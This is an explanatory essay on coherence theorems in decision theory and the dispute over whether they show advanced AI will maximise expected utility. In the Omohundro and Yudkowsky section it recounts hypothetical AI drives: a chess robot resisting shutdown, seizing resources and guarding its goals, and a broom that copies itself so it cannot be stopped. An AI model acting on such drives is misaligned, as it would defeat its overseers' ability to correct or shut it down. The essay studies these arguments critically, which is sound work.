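# The assumptions behind coherence theorems for goal-directed agents, and how to state them

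## The coherence argument and the terms it uses

Coherence theorems are results in decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices are related. An agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The theorems link consistency in an agent's preferences, or its avoidance of choices that defeat its own purposes, to a mathematical description of the agent as maximising expected utility. Roughly, an agent that maximises expected utility always picks the option with the best average score.

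Researchers concerned with the risks of advanced AI took up these results because they seem to allow predictions about machines far more capable than people, even though nobody knows how engineers will build those machines or what goals they will have. If every agent that avoids defeating itself must behave like an expected-utility maximiser, then researchers can predict something about how such machines will behave before they exist. Whether the theorems support this conclusion depends on their assumptions, and understanding those requires some vocabulary.

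### Preferences, lotteries and utility

An *outcome* is whatever the agent's preferences rank. It might be a holiday, a bank balance, the state of the world at a particular time or the history of the universe; the mathematics works with any of them. A *lottery* assigns outcomes probabilities that add up to 1. A sure thing is a lottery with all the probability on one outcome. The outcomes and the lotteries over them make up the *domain* of the agent's preferences.

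The basic relation is *weak preference*, "at least as preferred as", which I will write A ≽ B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines two further relations from it:

- The agent *strictly prefers* A to B when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
- The agent is *indifferent* between A and B when A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold.

In the remaining case, neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds. An axiom called completeness rules this case out, and people disagree about whether it should. They also disagree about what a preference is. Many economists treat it as only a disposition to choose, whereas most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consider it a judgement that explains the choice.

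A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. If we know only the agent's ranking, any numbers in the same order would do, so averaging them is meaningless. Suppose one pair of outcomes has utilities 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. At even odds, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. But we could change the 5 to a 10 without changing the ranking, and then the second pair would have the higher average, 5.

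Lotteries fix this. Suppose a holidaymaker likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Now look for the gamble between those two that the holidaymaker finds exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If it is the one with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale, at 0.75. The *expected utility* of any lottery is then the sum, over its outcomes, of probability times utility:

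EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

So for two gambles between Cardiff and Amsterdam:

- 60% Cardiff: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60, which is below 0.75, so an expected-utility maximiser takes Bangkok.
- 80% Cardiff: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, which is above 0.75, so it takes the gamble.

A utility function *represents* an agent's preferences when its expected values put the options in the same order as the preferences do. The function need not correspond to anything inside the agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with a hospital administrator named Robert in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay for Arbital, a website of mathematical explanations. Robert has $100 million and cares only about saving lives. Suppose no rearrangement of his spending would save anyone else. Then, leaving aside projects too big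 for what remains in his budget, an observer can find a price per life, say $500,000, such that Robert funded every project that cost less per life and turned down every project that cost more. The price is part of the observer's description, and Robert may never have thought of one or may even find the idea repulsive. If nothing on offer cost between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

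The last term is *dominated strategy*. A strategy is dominated when some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and at least as good in all the others. In an example from Arbital, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, when she could have kept her original 8 apples and 1 orange by not trading. Her strategy is dominated as long as she prefers more apples to fewer, regardless of how many apples an orange is worth to her.

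Choosing a dominated option is a more serious fault than choosing one with low expected utility. The holidaymaker who swaps Bangkok for the 60% gamble lowers their expected utility, but they might well end up in Cardiff, which they like best, so the swap is not dominated. A coherence theorem would be striking because nearly anyone would want to avoid dominated options, and the theorem would derive the whole method of weighted averages from that aim.

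### The argument in three steps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who thinks the coherence argument fails, reconstructs it along these lines:

1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximising expected utility.

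Step 1 is a claim about existing theorems, so one can check it by reading them. Thornley did, and he denies that it correctly describes any of those usually cited (von Neumann and Morgenstern's, Savage's, the complete class theorem and others). Step 2 is a prediction about machines, which no theorem could establish.

Writers describe the fault in step 1 in terms of exploitation, Dutch books or *money pumps*. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. A money pump is a series of offers that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Philosophers have long used money pumps to argue that a rational agent *ought* to have consistent preferences. In the coherence argument, they are instead grounds for predicting what a certain kind of machine *will* be like, so the argument depends on facts about machines in a way that the philosophers' version does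 not.

An agent is "liable" to pursue a dominated strategy if some possible sequence of offers would lead it into one, even if it never meets that sequence. The conclusion therefore follows only if step 2 means that advanced agents will be free of this weakness even in situations they never face. That is a lot to expect of any real system, but the first person to make the argument about AI gave a reason to expect it.

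### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Steve Omohundro (2007) explained that the economists' theorems begin with a list of axioms that a rational agent is supposed to accept, and that it is hard to argue that a machine with a complicated history will obey such a list. He thought it much stronger to show that breaking the axioms harms the machine. He therefore recast the arguments in terms of "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. Vulnerabilities can arise when the agent knows what each choice will bring, when it faces known odds, as at roulette, or when it has to estimate the odds itself, as at a horse race. He said that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, with a utility function and a set of probabilities.

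Omohundro argued that a self-improving machine would look ahead, search itself for weaknesses that nothing had yet exposed, and repair them. He contrasted this with evolution, using the example of a bird that took its reflection in the bumper of his family's car for a rival and flew into it for hours, returning every day for a month. Evolution removes such behavior only where it leaves animals with fewer offspring, and the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the paper behind the talk, therefore concluded that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture drawn from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a ten-minute version for a workshop in Memphis the following March, was a little more guarded, allowing that a system would want to remove all its irrationalities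 only if doing so did not take too many resources.

Yudkowsky's essay made the argument familiar to a wider circle. He describes a large family of theorems that all point to the same core properties, and he sums them up in a slogan about not shooting yourself in the foot. He also softens step 2 by noting that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, so even a very powerful machine will have lapses. But if the lapses are too subtle for people to spot, he suggests on Arbital, it may make sense *from our perspective* to treat the machine as consistent.

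Circular preferences are the usual introduction to the subject, but they don't involve probabilities. In a 2016 talk at Stanford, which appears in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky used two choices that do. Most people would take a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million. Most would also take a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). Halving both sides gives 0.5 × u($1m) > 0.45 × u($5m), but the second choice requires the reverse.

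The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin toss added before it. You play if the coin lands heads and get nothing if it lands tails. Suppose a switch determines which of the first two gambles you will play on heads, and it starts on the safe million. Before the toss, you are choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, and you pay a penny to flip the switch to the risky option. The coin lands heads. The safe option is now a certain $1 million, and you pay another penny to flip the switch back. If you had left the switch alone, you would have the same million and two more cents.

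All this was supposed to have fairly alarming consequences. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's example was a robot that only wants to play chess. It will resist being turned off, because it would then play no more chess. It will try to get more computers and energy, because they allow more chess. It will also guard its utility function against changes, because a future version with different goals might not play at all. Yudkowsky's equivalent, in the MIRI talk, is an enchanted broom whose utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The broom keeps pouring because there is always some small chance that the cauldron is not quite full, and it builds other brooms in case someone stops it. Yudkowsky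 used the coherence argument to justify describing advanced agents in terms of utility functions rather than the learning methods that produced them.

Step 3 is the claim that *some* utility function fits the agent. It doesn't specify which one, so none of this strictly follows from it. Deriving the drives requires a further claim, that an agent can achieve almost any goal better if it has more resources and is still running to use them. Omohundro made that claim explicitly, and he accepted that an agent whose main goals conflicted with the drives would not have to follow them, though it would lose something by holding back.

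### The traveller who goes in a circle

The most popular illustration of the idea is a person who cannot settle on a city. Omohundro's version drives between Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley, while Yudkowsky's takes a series of Uber rides. In Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the traveller goes from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, and pays $50 for each trip.

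On the obvious reading, the traveller strictly prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley, each time strongly enough to pay $50 for the move. After one lap they are back where they began, $150 poorer. If nothing about them changes, they will set off again, and ten laps will cost $1,500. Staying put would have left them in the same city with all their money, so the round trip looks like a dominated strategy. No utility function can represent these preferences either. San Jose would need a higher number than San Francisco, Berkeley a higher one than San Jose, and San Francisco a higher one than Berkeley, so San Francisco's number would have to be higher than itself.

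The money in the example stands for any resource the traveller might waste, such as time. A traveller who doesn't care about dollars still loses an afternoon, even if nobody is trying to swindle them. The example also doesn't show which city is best. There are six ways to rank three cities without ties, and any of them would keep the traveller from paying to go round in circles.

How bad the $150 loss is depends on details the story leaves out. One is whether the traveller ranks cities, cities together with the money they have left, or whole itineraries. A traveller who ranks itineraries may think a trip round the bay is worth $150, in which case they have lost nothing by their own standards. Another is what the traveller knew in advance. If they knew from the start that all three rides would be offered and that they would accept each one, they could see that paying the first $50 would lead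 to being back in San Francisco $150 poorer, and they might refuse the first ride without changing any of their preferences. If they learned of each ride only on arriving in the next city, they could not have foreseen this, and it is much less clear whether the loss shows a fault in their preferences or only a gap in their knowledge.

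## What talk of an agent "trying to achieve things" leaves out

The traveller's story leaves out what the traveller ranks and what they knew. English summaries of the coherence argument have the same problem because they use everyday words such as "want", "try" and "give up". Each word stands for a mathematical object that somebody has to specify before any theorem applies.

### Translating the slogans

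Yudkowsky ends his Arbital essay by saying that if you aren't "wantonly giving up things you say you want", your behaviour will have the shape of expected utility. Earlier he mentions "all the thingies it's trying to optimize". *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, states a version of this as advice: "you are best off assigning consistent numerical values" to whatever you care about and then going for the highest expected total.

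"Things" stands for the domain of preference, which determines what counts as a loss. Yudkowsky first supposes that Robert, a hospital administrator, cares only about the number of lives he saves. He then supposes that Robert values one ten-year-old as much as five seventy-year-olds, and has him move $100,000 from saving 8 old people to saving 2 children. This saves 6 fewer lives, which would be a loss if Robert cared only about the number. Under the second preference he gains, because 2 children are worth as much to him as 10 old people.

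"Want" and "care about" stand for the relation of weak preference, but they don't specify which axioms it obeys. "Say you want" also brings in the agent's statements, which may not match the agent's preferences. If Robert says that all lives count equally but spends his money as if they didn't, he may be giving up what he says he wants, or he may want something else. An observer who goes only by his choices will conclude that he wants something else.

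"Giving up" and "shooting yourself in the foot" stand for following a dominated strategy, or something close to it. Yudkowsky's slogan has the form "if you avoid shooting yourself in the foot in sense X, you will have coherence property Y". In the traveller's case, X is paying to go in a circle, and Y is having no circular preferences. Being an expected-utility maximiser requires much more than having no circular preferences, but because the same phrase is used for every case, readers can easily assume that avoiding one kind of dominated strategy is enough to have all the coherence properties.

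By the definition in the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a money-pump argument has to show that an otherwise rational agent who breaks some requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for what it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. A traveller who hears of each ride only on arriving in the next city lacks that knowledge, so the traveller's losses don't count.

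In the AI Impacts version, "best off" means highest in the agent's own ranking, which assumes the agent has one. "Numerical values" refers to a utility function, and "expected" assumes probabilities. The theorems assign numbers to whole outcomes, so the version goes beyond them if its total is meant to add up the separate values of the things you care about. An outcome's value need not be such a sum, since a left shoe and a right shoe are worth far more together than the sum of what each is worth alone.

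"Trying" is the hardest word to translate. At a minimum it stands for a choice rule, since an agent that preferred an outcome but never acted on that preference wouldn't be trying to bring it about. It also suggests that the preference lasts for a while. On a stronger reading, it stands for the whole conclusion of the coherence argument.

### What "trying" already grants

The stronger reading came up in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The person who started it asked why an agent with circular preferences couldn't just notice the scheme and refuse the trades. One answer was that money-pump arguments have force because we want to describe the parts of a system that are "about achieving things in the world". A ranking without cycles is much more useful for that purpose, and anyone who wants to describe other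 parts of the system is free to drop it.

Another reader objected that this was far too loose. The reader said that "trying to achieve things" here means making a single choice, by picking the option with the highest expected value for the resulting state of the world. But that is expected-utility maximisation, so anyone who agrees that an agent is trying to achieve things in this sense has already accepted the conclusion. In ordinary English, we would also say that someone is trying to achieve something when they care about how events unfold along the way, and money-pump arguments apply much less to such a person.

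The general criticism is that saying an agent is trying to achieve something already assumes it has a stable ranking over some set of outcomes, with success above failure. I think this is right, but how much it assumes depends on how many goals the agent has. Yudkowsky's enchanted broom has one goal, a full cauldron. The cauldron is either full or empty, so if the broom always prefers better odds of a full one, it already maximises expected utility, and no theorem about money pumps is needed. The informal argument works best in cases like this, where there is almost nothing left to prove. Someone who is trying to finish a novel and also be a good parent has two goals. Doing both is better than doing one, but suppose a new job would raise the chance of finishing the novel by ten percentage points and lower the chance of being a good parent by five. We can't infer from their trying to do both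 how they rank the job against staying put, or whether they rank the two at all.

A reader made a similar complaint about a small theorem that the AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell published in 2024, on which patterns of choice could be best for some set of values over final states. He said that starting with utilities over outcomes, which the agent is trying to maximise, assumes most of what has to be proved. A coherence theorem usually starts with preferences, and the hard part is deriving utilities from them. Wentworth replied that he had argued elsewhere that optimising a part of the world amounts to maximising some utility function over it, and that the new theorem added an agent to that picture. The reader accepted this and said he had misunderstood the theorem's purpose. He was still right that the theorem starts by assuming values over outcomes. It can be used to test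 whether behaviour fits such values, but it doesn't show why an agent should have them.

Wentworth conceded something similar about the classic theorems in *What do coherence arguments actually prove*, a LessWrong discussion from the same year. He wrote that none of them shows, in any interesting sense, that powerful agents are expected-utility maximisers. The theorems start by assuming a list of properties that powerful agents don't obviously have.

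### Shah's money-pump theorem

The longest argument over wording followed Thornley's 2023 essay, which denied that any theorem makes step 1 of the coherence argument true. He had contrasted theorems, which one can prove without substantive assumptions, with money-pump arguments, which rest on assumptions that could be false. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought this was confused, because theorems usually have the form "suppose X, then Y", and he considered X an assumption. Thornley answered that X is only an antecedent. "If James is a bachelor, then James is unmarried" is true whether or not James is a bachelor, so asserting it assumes nothing about James.

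To show that coherence theorems do exist, Shah wrote one. Let W be a finite set of possible worlds. For any current world x and proposed world y, let A(x, y) be the amount of money the agent would pay to switch from x to y. A negative amount means that someone would have to pay the agent. A money pump is a sequence of worlds that ends where it began and along which the agent's payments add up to more than zero. The theorem is:

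If no money pump exists, then whenever A(w₁, w₂) > 0 and A(w₂, w₃) > 0, it follows that A(w₃, w₁) < 0.

To prove this, suppose the first two amounts are positive and the third is zero or more. Then the payments around the loop w₁, w₂, w₃, w₁ add up to more than zero, so the loop is a money pump, which contradicts the assumption that there are none. For example, if the agent would pay $3 for the first switch and $2 for the second, it must demand at least $5 to switch back. If it switched back for free, a trader could collect $5 a lap.

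Shah pointed out that his theorem has assumptions hidden in its *type signature*, which specifies a function's inputs and outputs. Here the signature is A: W × W → ℝ, so A takes two worlds and returns one real number.

One hidden assumption is that the agent doesn't change over time, so its preferences are described without reference to the date. Someone who likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays might pay $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday. The right price for going from red to green depends on the day, so no single number is correct. If we ignore the day and write down $1 in both directions, this sensible person looks vulnerable to a money pump.

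The other assumption Shah named is completeness. Every pair of worlds has a price, so the agent always has an answer. This is nearly the completeness axiom, but I don't think the type alone implies it. Suppose I would want $1 to swap a mug for a certain book, and $1 to swap the book back for the mug. Both prices exist and equal −1. Nobody can pump money out of me, since each round trip costs the trader $2. Yet if "at least as preferred" means "would accept in a free swap", then neither the mug nor the book is at least as preferred as the other.

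To rule this out we have to add that the price of a switch is always minus the price of switching back, so that A(x, y) = −A(y, x). That small addition makes the theorem far stronger. Any loop run backwards now has the opposite total, so if no loop has a positive total, every loop must come to exactly zero. Pick some world w₀ and define u(x) as A(w₀, x). The loop from w₀ to x to y and back then gives:

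u(x) + A(x, y) − u(y) = 0, and therefore A(x, y) = u(y) − u(x)

The agent now has a utility function measured in dollars. The original theorem only rules out certain cycles, but an English summary such as "an agent that nobody can money-pump has consistent values" would fit both versions.

A money pump also requires a narrow definition of "world." The agent has to be able to return to the *same* world after paying, so a world can't include how much money the agent has left or a record of how it got there. Otherwise, no real series of trades could complete a loop. One contributor to *A confusion about preference orderings* concluded more generally that money-pump arguments against cyclic preferences treat preferences as being about states at a particular time, and that they fail without some assumption, perhaps a realistic one, about how the agent's preferences are structured.

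Thornley accepted that Shah had proved a theorem, but said it shows only that the agent's strict preferences don't form a cycle, whereas step 1 needs the agent to be representable as an expected-utility maximiser. Shah's theorem doesn't include lotteries. It also doesn't establish the kind of transitivity that the standard theorems use, on which A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. For a counterexample, suppose we add to the mug and the book a pen that I would swap for either of them, in either direction, for nothing. Every price is then zero or negative, so no money pump exists. Yet I would trade the mug for the pen and the pen for the book, but not the mug for the book. Transitivity fails because I don't rank the mug and the book against each other, which fits a point Thornley took from Gustafsson, that a money pump for this stronger transitivity needs completeness first.

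### How much a summary may leave out

After this exchange, Shah agreed that there are no coherence theorems on Thornley's definition. He thought the definition was odd, because it allowed a theorem no assumption except that the agent avoids dominated strategies. They still disagreed about whether people who had written loosely about coherence theorems had made a mistake.

Shah thought they mostly hadn't. He argued that turning mathematics into English always loses information, much of it from places like type signatures, where even a careful reader may not see an assumption. A writer has to choose which assumptions to mention, so it is unfair to call a summary false just because it omits one. He would have had more sympathy if Thornley had asked researchers to highlight completeness, though he himself advised highlighting the assumption that the system has preferences, or is goal-directed,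 in the first place. He said that nobody can argue for AI risk from coherence theorems alone, and that there are plausible arguments for expecting goal-directed AI that don't depend on them. Thornley agreed with both points.

He didn't agree that the omission was excusable. Writers who had in mind the complete class theorem, a result about rules for acting on observations, only had to begin with "If an agent has complete, transitive preferences". He later wrote in *What do coherence arguments actually prove* that the mistake is not benign, because completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the coherence argument is supposed to establish.

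I think Thornley is right about this. Leaving out an assumption is harmless if readers would grant it anyway or if it has little to do with the conclusion. But completeness is part of the conclusion, because any agent that can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser has complete preferences, since any two utilities can be compared. A reader who doesn't know that completeness was assumed will think the theorem proves more than it does.

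### The case for talking informally

In a note on Arbital, Yudkowsky calls his examples intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and does not claim they are proofs. He considers the complete class theorem the real argument for weighting utilities by probabilities, but admits that he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. His case rests on the number of theorems. He compares them to spotlights shining on one structure from different angles, and says that no rival to expected utility has nearly as many pointing at it.

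He also thinks that people learn to see the structure by practice. In a 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, part of which appears in *What do coherence arguments actually prove*, he complained that his essay hadn't been enough to teach people this, because they hadn't done as many "homework problems" as he had. One exercise he suggested was to take an agent whose choices supposedly don't fit expected utility, work out how to pump money from it, and repeat this a few dozen times. The person who started the LessWrong discussion asked where to find such problems.

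People learn much of their mathematics by working examples before they can state the general result, and someone who has found how twenty different agents lose resources will probably be quicker to see how the twenty-first does. But whoever sets the exercises also decides what the outcomes are and whether the agent's prices stay fixed, so the student gets no practice in questioning those choices. Similarly, if several theorems all assume completeness, their agreement can't be evidence for it.

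Yudkowsky's reply to Thornley shows how informal wording can hide an assumption. To argue for completeness, he said that whenever an agent can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped his money pump, and that an agent with "no preference one way or the other" wouldn't object. In ordinary English, "no preference" covers both indifference and a preferential gap. And "wouldn't object" is a choice rule under which the agent accepts any swap it has no preference against, whatever it has turned down before. Thornley denies that an advanced agent has to choose that way.

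### Which disagreements are about words

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that Thornley's title, "There are no coherence theorems", is plainly wrong, because the theorems exist and are relevant to whether agents act coherently. He drew a comparison with Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining ranked ballots can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. He likened the title to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because Arrow's assumptions don't always hold, and then accusing everyone who had mentioned such theorems of an error. He said this would justifiably annoy people who study voting. He later said he chose the example because he does think Arrow's theorem has gaps, and that the productive thing is to write about them.

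Thornley answered that people could use "coherence theorem" however they liked, and step 1 would still be false. The dispute over the title is therefore about wording. Under Habryka's looser definition, a coherence theorem shows that an agent which follows certain principles has a certain property, and many such theorems exist. No theorem meets Thornley's definition, and Shah agreed with this despite disliking the definition. Whether to call completeness an assumption or an antecedent is also a question of wording.

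Habryka also had a substantive objection. He found completeness quite reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system that lacked it, in a situation that didn't seem silly. Thornley said he was working on it. Definitions can't settle whether such systems are possible, and the answer has practical consequences. Thornley suspects that researchers neglected incomplete preferences as a way to build AI systems that let people shut them down because they believed coherence theorems had ruled such systems out.

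Shah's and Thornley's proposed warnings are also about different things. Yudkowsky asked Thornley how his argument differed from pointing at a rock and saying that the complete class theorem doesn't apply to it because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that the theorem can apply to a rock, since we can describe it as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. But a rock isn't trying to achieve anything. The would-be novelist is trying to achieve two things and may have no ranking of the trade-offs between them. So a reader told only that an agent has goals, or only that it has complete preferences, can't infer the other.

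## What the representation theorems assume and conclude

Completeness is one of four axioms in a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Theirs is the best known of the *representation theorems*, which show that if preferences meet certain conditions, some utility function represents them. Savage's theorem and the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem are also representation theorems. Writers on AI have cited all three as coherence theorems, along with Cox's theorem, which is only about beliefs.

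### Von Neumann and Morgenstern: known odds

Von Neumann and Morgenstern suppose that the agent has a preference relation over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries that nobody would ever offer. They also suppose that only the overall probability of each outcome matters. A coin toss whose prize is a second toss for a car therefore counts as the same lottery as a single 25% chance of the car. This rules out an agent that prefers the two tosses because it enjoys the suspense.

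Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The axioms hold for all lotteries A, B and C:

- *Completeness.* A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent ranks every pair, counting ties as rankings.
- *Transitivity.* If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Independence.* For every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same chance of the same third thing into both options leaves their ranking as it was.
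- *Continuity.* If A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. Nothing is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it, and nothing is so good that the tiniest chance of it beats everything else.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all lotteries L and M:

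L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M)

The function u is unique up to positive affine transformation, meaning that another function v represents the same preferences exactly when v = au + b for some numbers a and b, with a greater than 0.

People have found apparent counterexamples to each axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer who cares most about speed when comparing cars A and B, safety when comparing B and C, and beauty when comparing A and C. The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks transitivity can fail in such cases. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car can't depend on which other car you compare it with. Many people seem to violate continuity when they say that no chance of winning $10 would make them accept a risk of death, but the same people would accept such a risk by crossing a road to pick up a $10 bill.

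The popular choices in Yudkowsky's example with $1 million and $5 million violate independence. So do many people's choices in a similar and more famous puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. In this version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
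| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ but prefer L₃ to L₄. The two choices differ only in the last column, where both gambles within each choice pay the same. By independence, that column shouldn't affect which gamble someone prefers, so no utility function over these sums of money represents both preferences.

### Building a utility function

A gardener prefers a greenhouse (A) to a shed (B), and a shed to nothing (C). If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, and she finds the shed as good as a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the greenhouse and a 0.3 chance of nothing, then u(B) = 0.7. The same method gave Bangkok a utility of 0.75 for the holidaymaker.

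We can now predict how she would choose between tickets we haven't asked her about. Suppose one gives a 50% chance of the shed and the other a 40% chance of the greenhouse, with nothing otherwise. The shed ticket is worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the greenhouse ticket is worth 0.40, so she should take the greenhouse ticket. If the chances are instead 90% for the shed and 60% for the greenhouse, the tickets are worth 0.63 and 0.60, and she should take the shed ticket. If she chooses differently, either she has broken an axiom or her preferences have changed since she answered the first question.

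The theorem's proof generalises this procedure. Independence implies that a higher chance of the greenhouse is always better than a lower one. So as the chance rises from 0 to 1, the gamble between greenhouse and nothing starts out worse than the shed and ends up better. Continuity guarantees that at some chance in between, the gamble is neither worse nor better. Completeness lets us call this indifference, whereas an agent with a preferential gap might have a whole range of such chances. Once every outcome has a number, independence lets us replace each prize in a lottery with the gamble between best and worst that is exactly as good. The lottery then reduces to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility.

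The scale is arbitrary. If we had set u(C) = 1 and u(A) = 5, the shed would have been 3.8, and every prediction would have been the same. We therefore can't say that one outcome is twice as good as another, although we can say that moving from nothing to a shed is a bigger improvement than moving from a shed to a greenhouse. We also can't compare two people's numbers. A second gardener with the same preferences might be overjoyed by a greenhouse, while the first considers it only the least bad option.

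The theorem shows that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them. Someone who doubts that such a function exists for an agent therefore has to doubt that the agent's preferences satisfy at least one of the axioms.

### Savage: odds from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the agent knows the odds of every lottery, but a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit doesn't know the odds of a storm, and even good weather records don't determine them for that day. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage therefore started without assuming any probabilities.

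Savage began with a set S of *states*, which are ways the world might be that the agent can't control, and a set of outcomes. An *event* is a set of states, and an *act* is a function from states to outcomes. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella gives a comfortable walk in states where it doesn't rain and a wet one in states where it does. The agent's preferences over acts obey seven postulates. An event is *null* if those preferences never depend on what acts give in its states.

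- P1: The agent's preferences over acts are complete and transitive.
- P2: If two acts give the same outcomes outside an event, then which of them the agent prefers doesn't depend on what those shared outcomes are.
- P3: On any event that isn't null, putting one outcome in place of another improves an act exactly when the agent prefers the new outcome to the old one.
- P4: Which of two events the agent would rather stake a prize on doesn't depend on the prize.
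- P5: The agent isn't indifferent between all acts.
- P6: If the agent strictly prefers f to g, then for any outcome x we can cut S into finitely many events so that changing f or g to x on any one of them leaves the strict preference in place.
- P7: If f is at least as good as every outcome that g might give, then f is at least as good as g, and likewise with "at least as good" reversed.

P2, the *sure-thing principle*, is the counterpart of independence. If we treat the ticket numbers as states, the common answers to Allais's questions violate P2. P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

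From these postulates Savage derived both a probability function P on events and a utility function u on outcomes, such that the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility. For an act that gives x₁ on event E₁, x₂ on event E₂ and so on, this is:

U(f) = P(E₁)u(x₁) + P(E₂)u(x₂) + …

P is unique, and u is unique up to positive affine transformation. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), which restates the theorem for use in physics, also states that u is bounded. So an agent can't satisfy all seven postulates if its utility rises by the same amount for each extra life saved, with no upper limit on the number of lives.

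Savage derives probabilities from the agent's preferences between bets. If the agent would rather win a prize when it rains than win the same prize when it snows, Savage infers that it thinks rain is more likely. P1 to P5 are enough to put events in order of likelihood, but, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains, they don't guarantee that any numerical probabilities fit that order. P6 provides the numbers by making it possible to divide S into any number of equally likely pieces. Suppose S is divided into 1,000 such pieces, and the agent would rather bet on rain than on 312 of them, but would rather bet on 313 of them than on rain. Then its probability of rain lies between 0.312 and 0.313, and using more pieces would narrow that range. With these probabilities, Savage could treat every act with finitely many outcomes as a lottery with known odds, and he used von Neumann and Morgenstern's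 theorem to get the utilities.

### What Savage needed in return

P6 can't hold if there are only finitely many states. Suppose the states are the six faces of a die, and you prefer a prize on faces 1, 2 and 3 to the same prize on faces 1 and 2. We can't divide the states more finely than single faces. But adding the prize on face 3 to the second bet makes the two bets identical, so you no longer strictly prefer the first.

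Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, point out that P1 to P5 are necessary for maximising expected utility, but P6 isn't. An agent that assigns each face of a die a probability of 1/6 and maximises expected utility is consistent, but it violates P6. So an agent that doesn't satisfy all of Savage's postulates may still be an expected-utility maximiser. Abdellaoui and Wakker prove a version of Savage's theorem with weaker conditions that covers some finite cases, including this one.

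Savage's theorem also requires the agent to rank every act, meaning every function from states to outcomes. With six states and ten outcomes, there are already a million acts. Some make no sense, such as one that gives a miserable wet walk whether or not it rains. Nobody could choose that act, but the agent has to rank it against all the others. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, calls the agents of standard Bayesian theory "maximally opinionated". He thinks the theory is essentially right for people who have already reached a consistent judgement about everything relevant to their decision, but that we are rarely in that position.

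The third requirement is that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state. "Having an umbrella" doesn't qualify as an outcome, since an umbrella is more useful in the rain. We could include the weather in the outcome, as "a miserable wet walk" does, but then the agent has to rank acts that result in a wet walk on a dry day.

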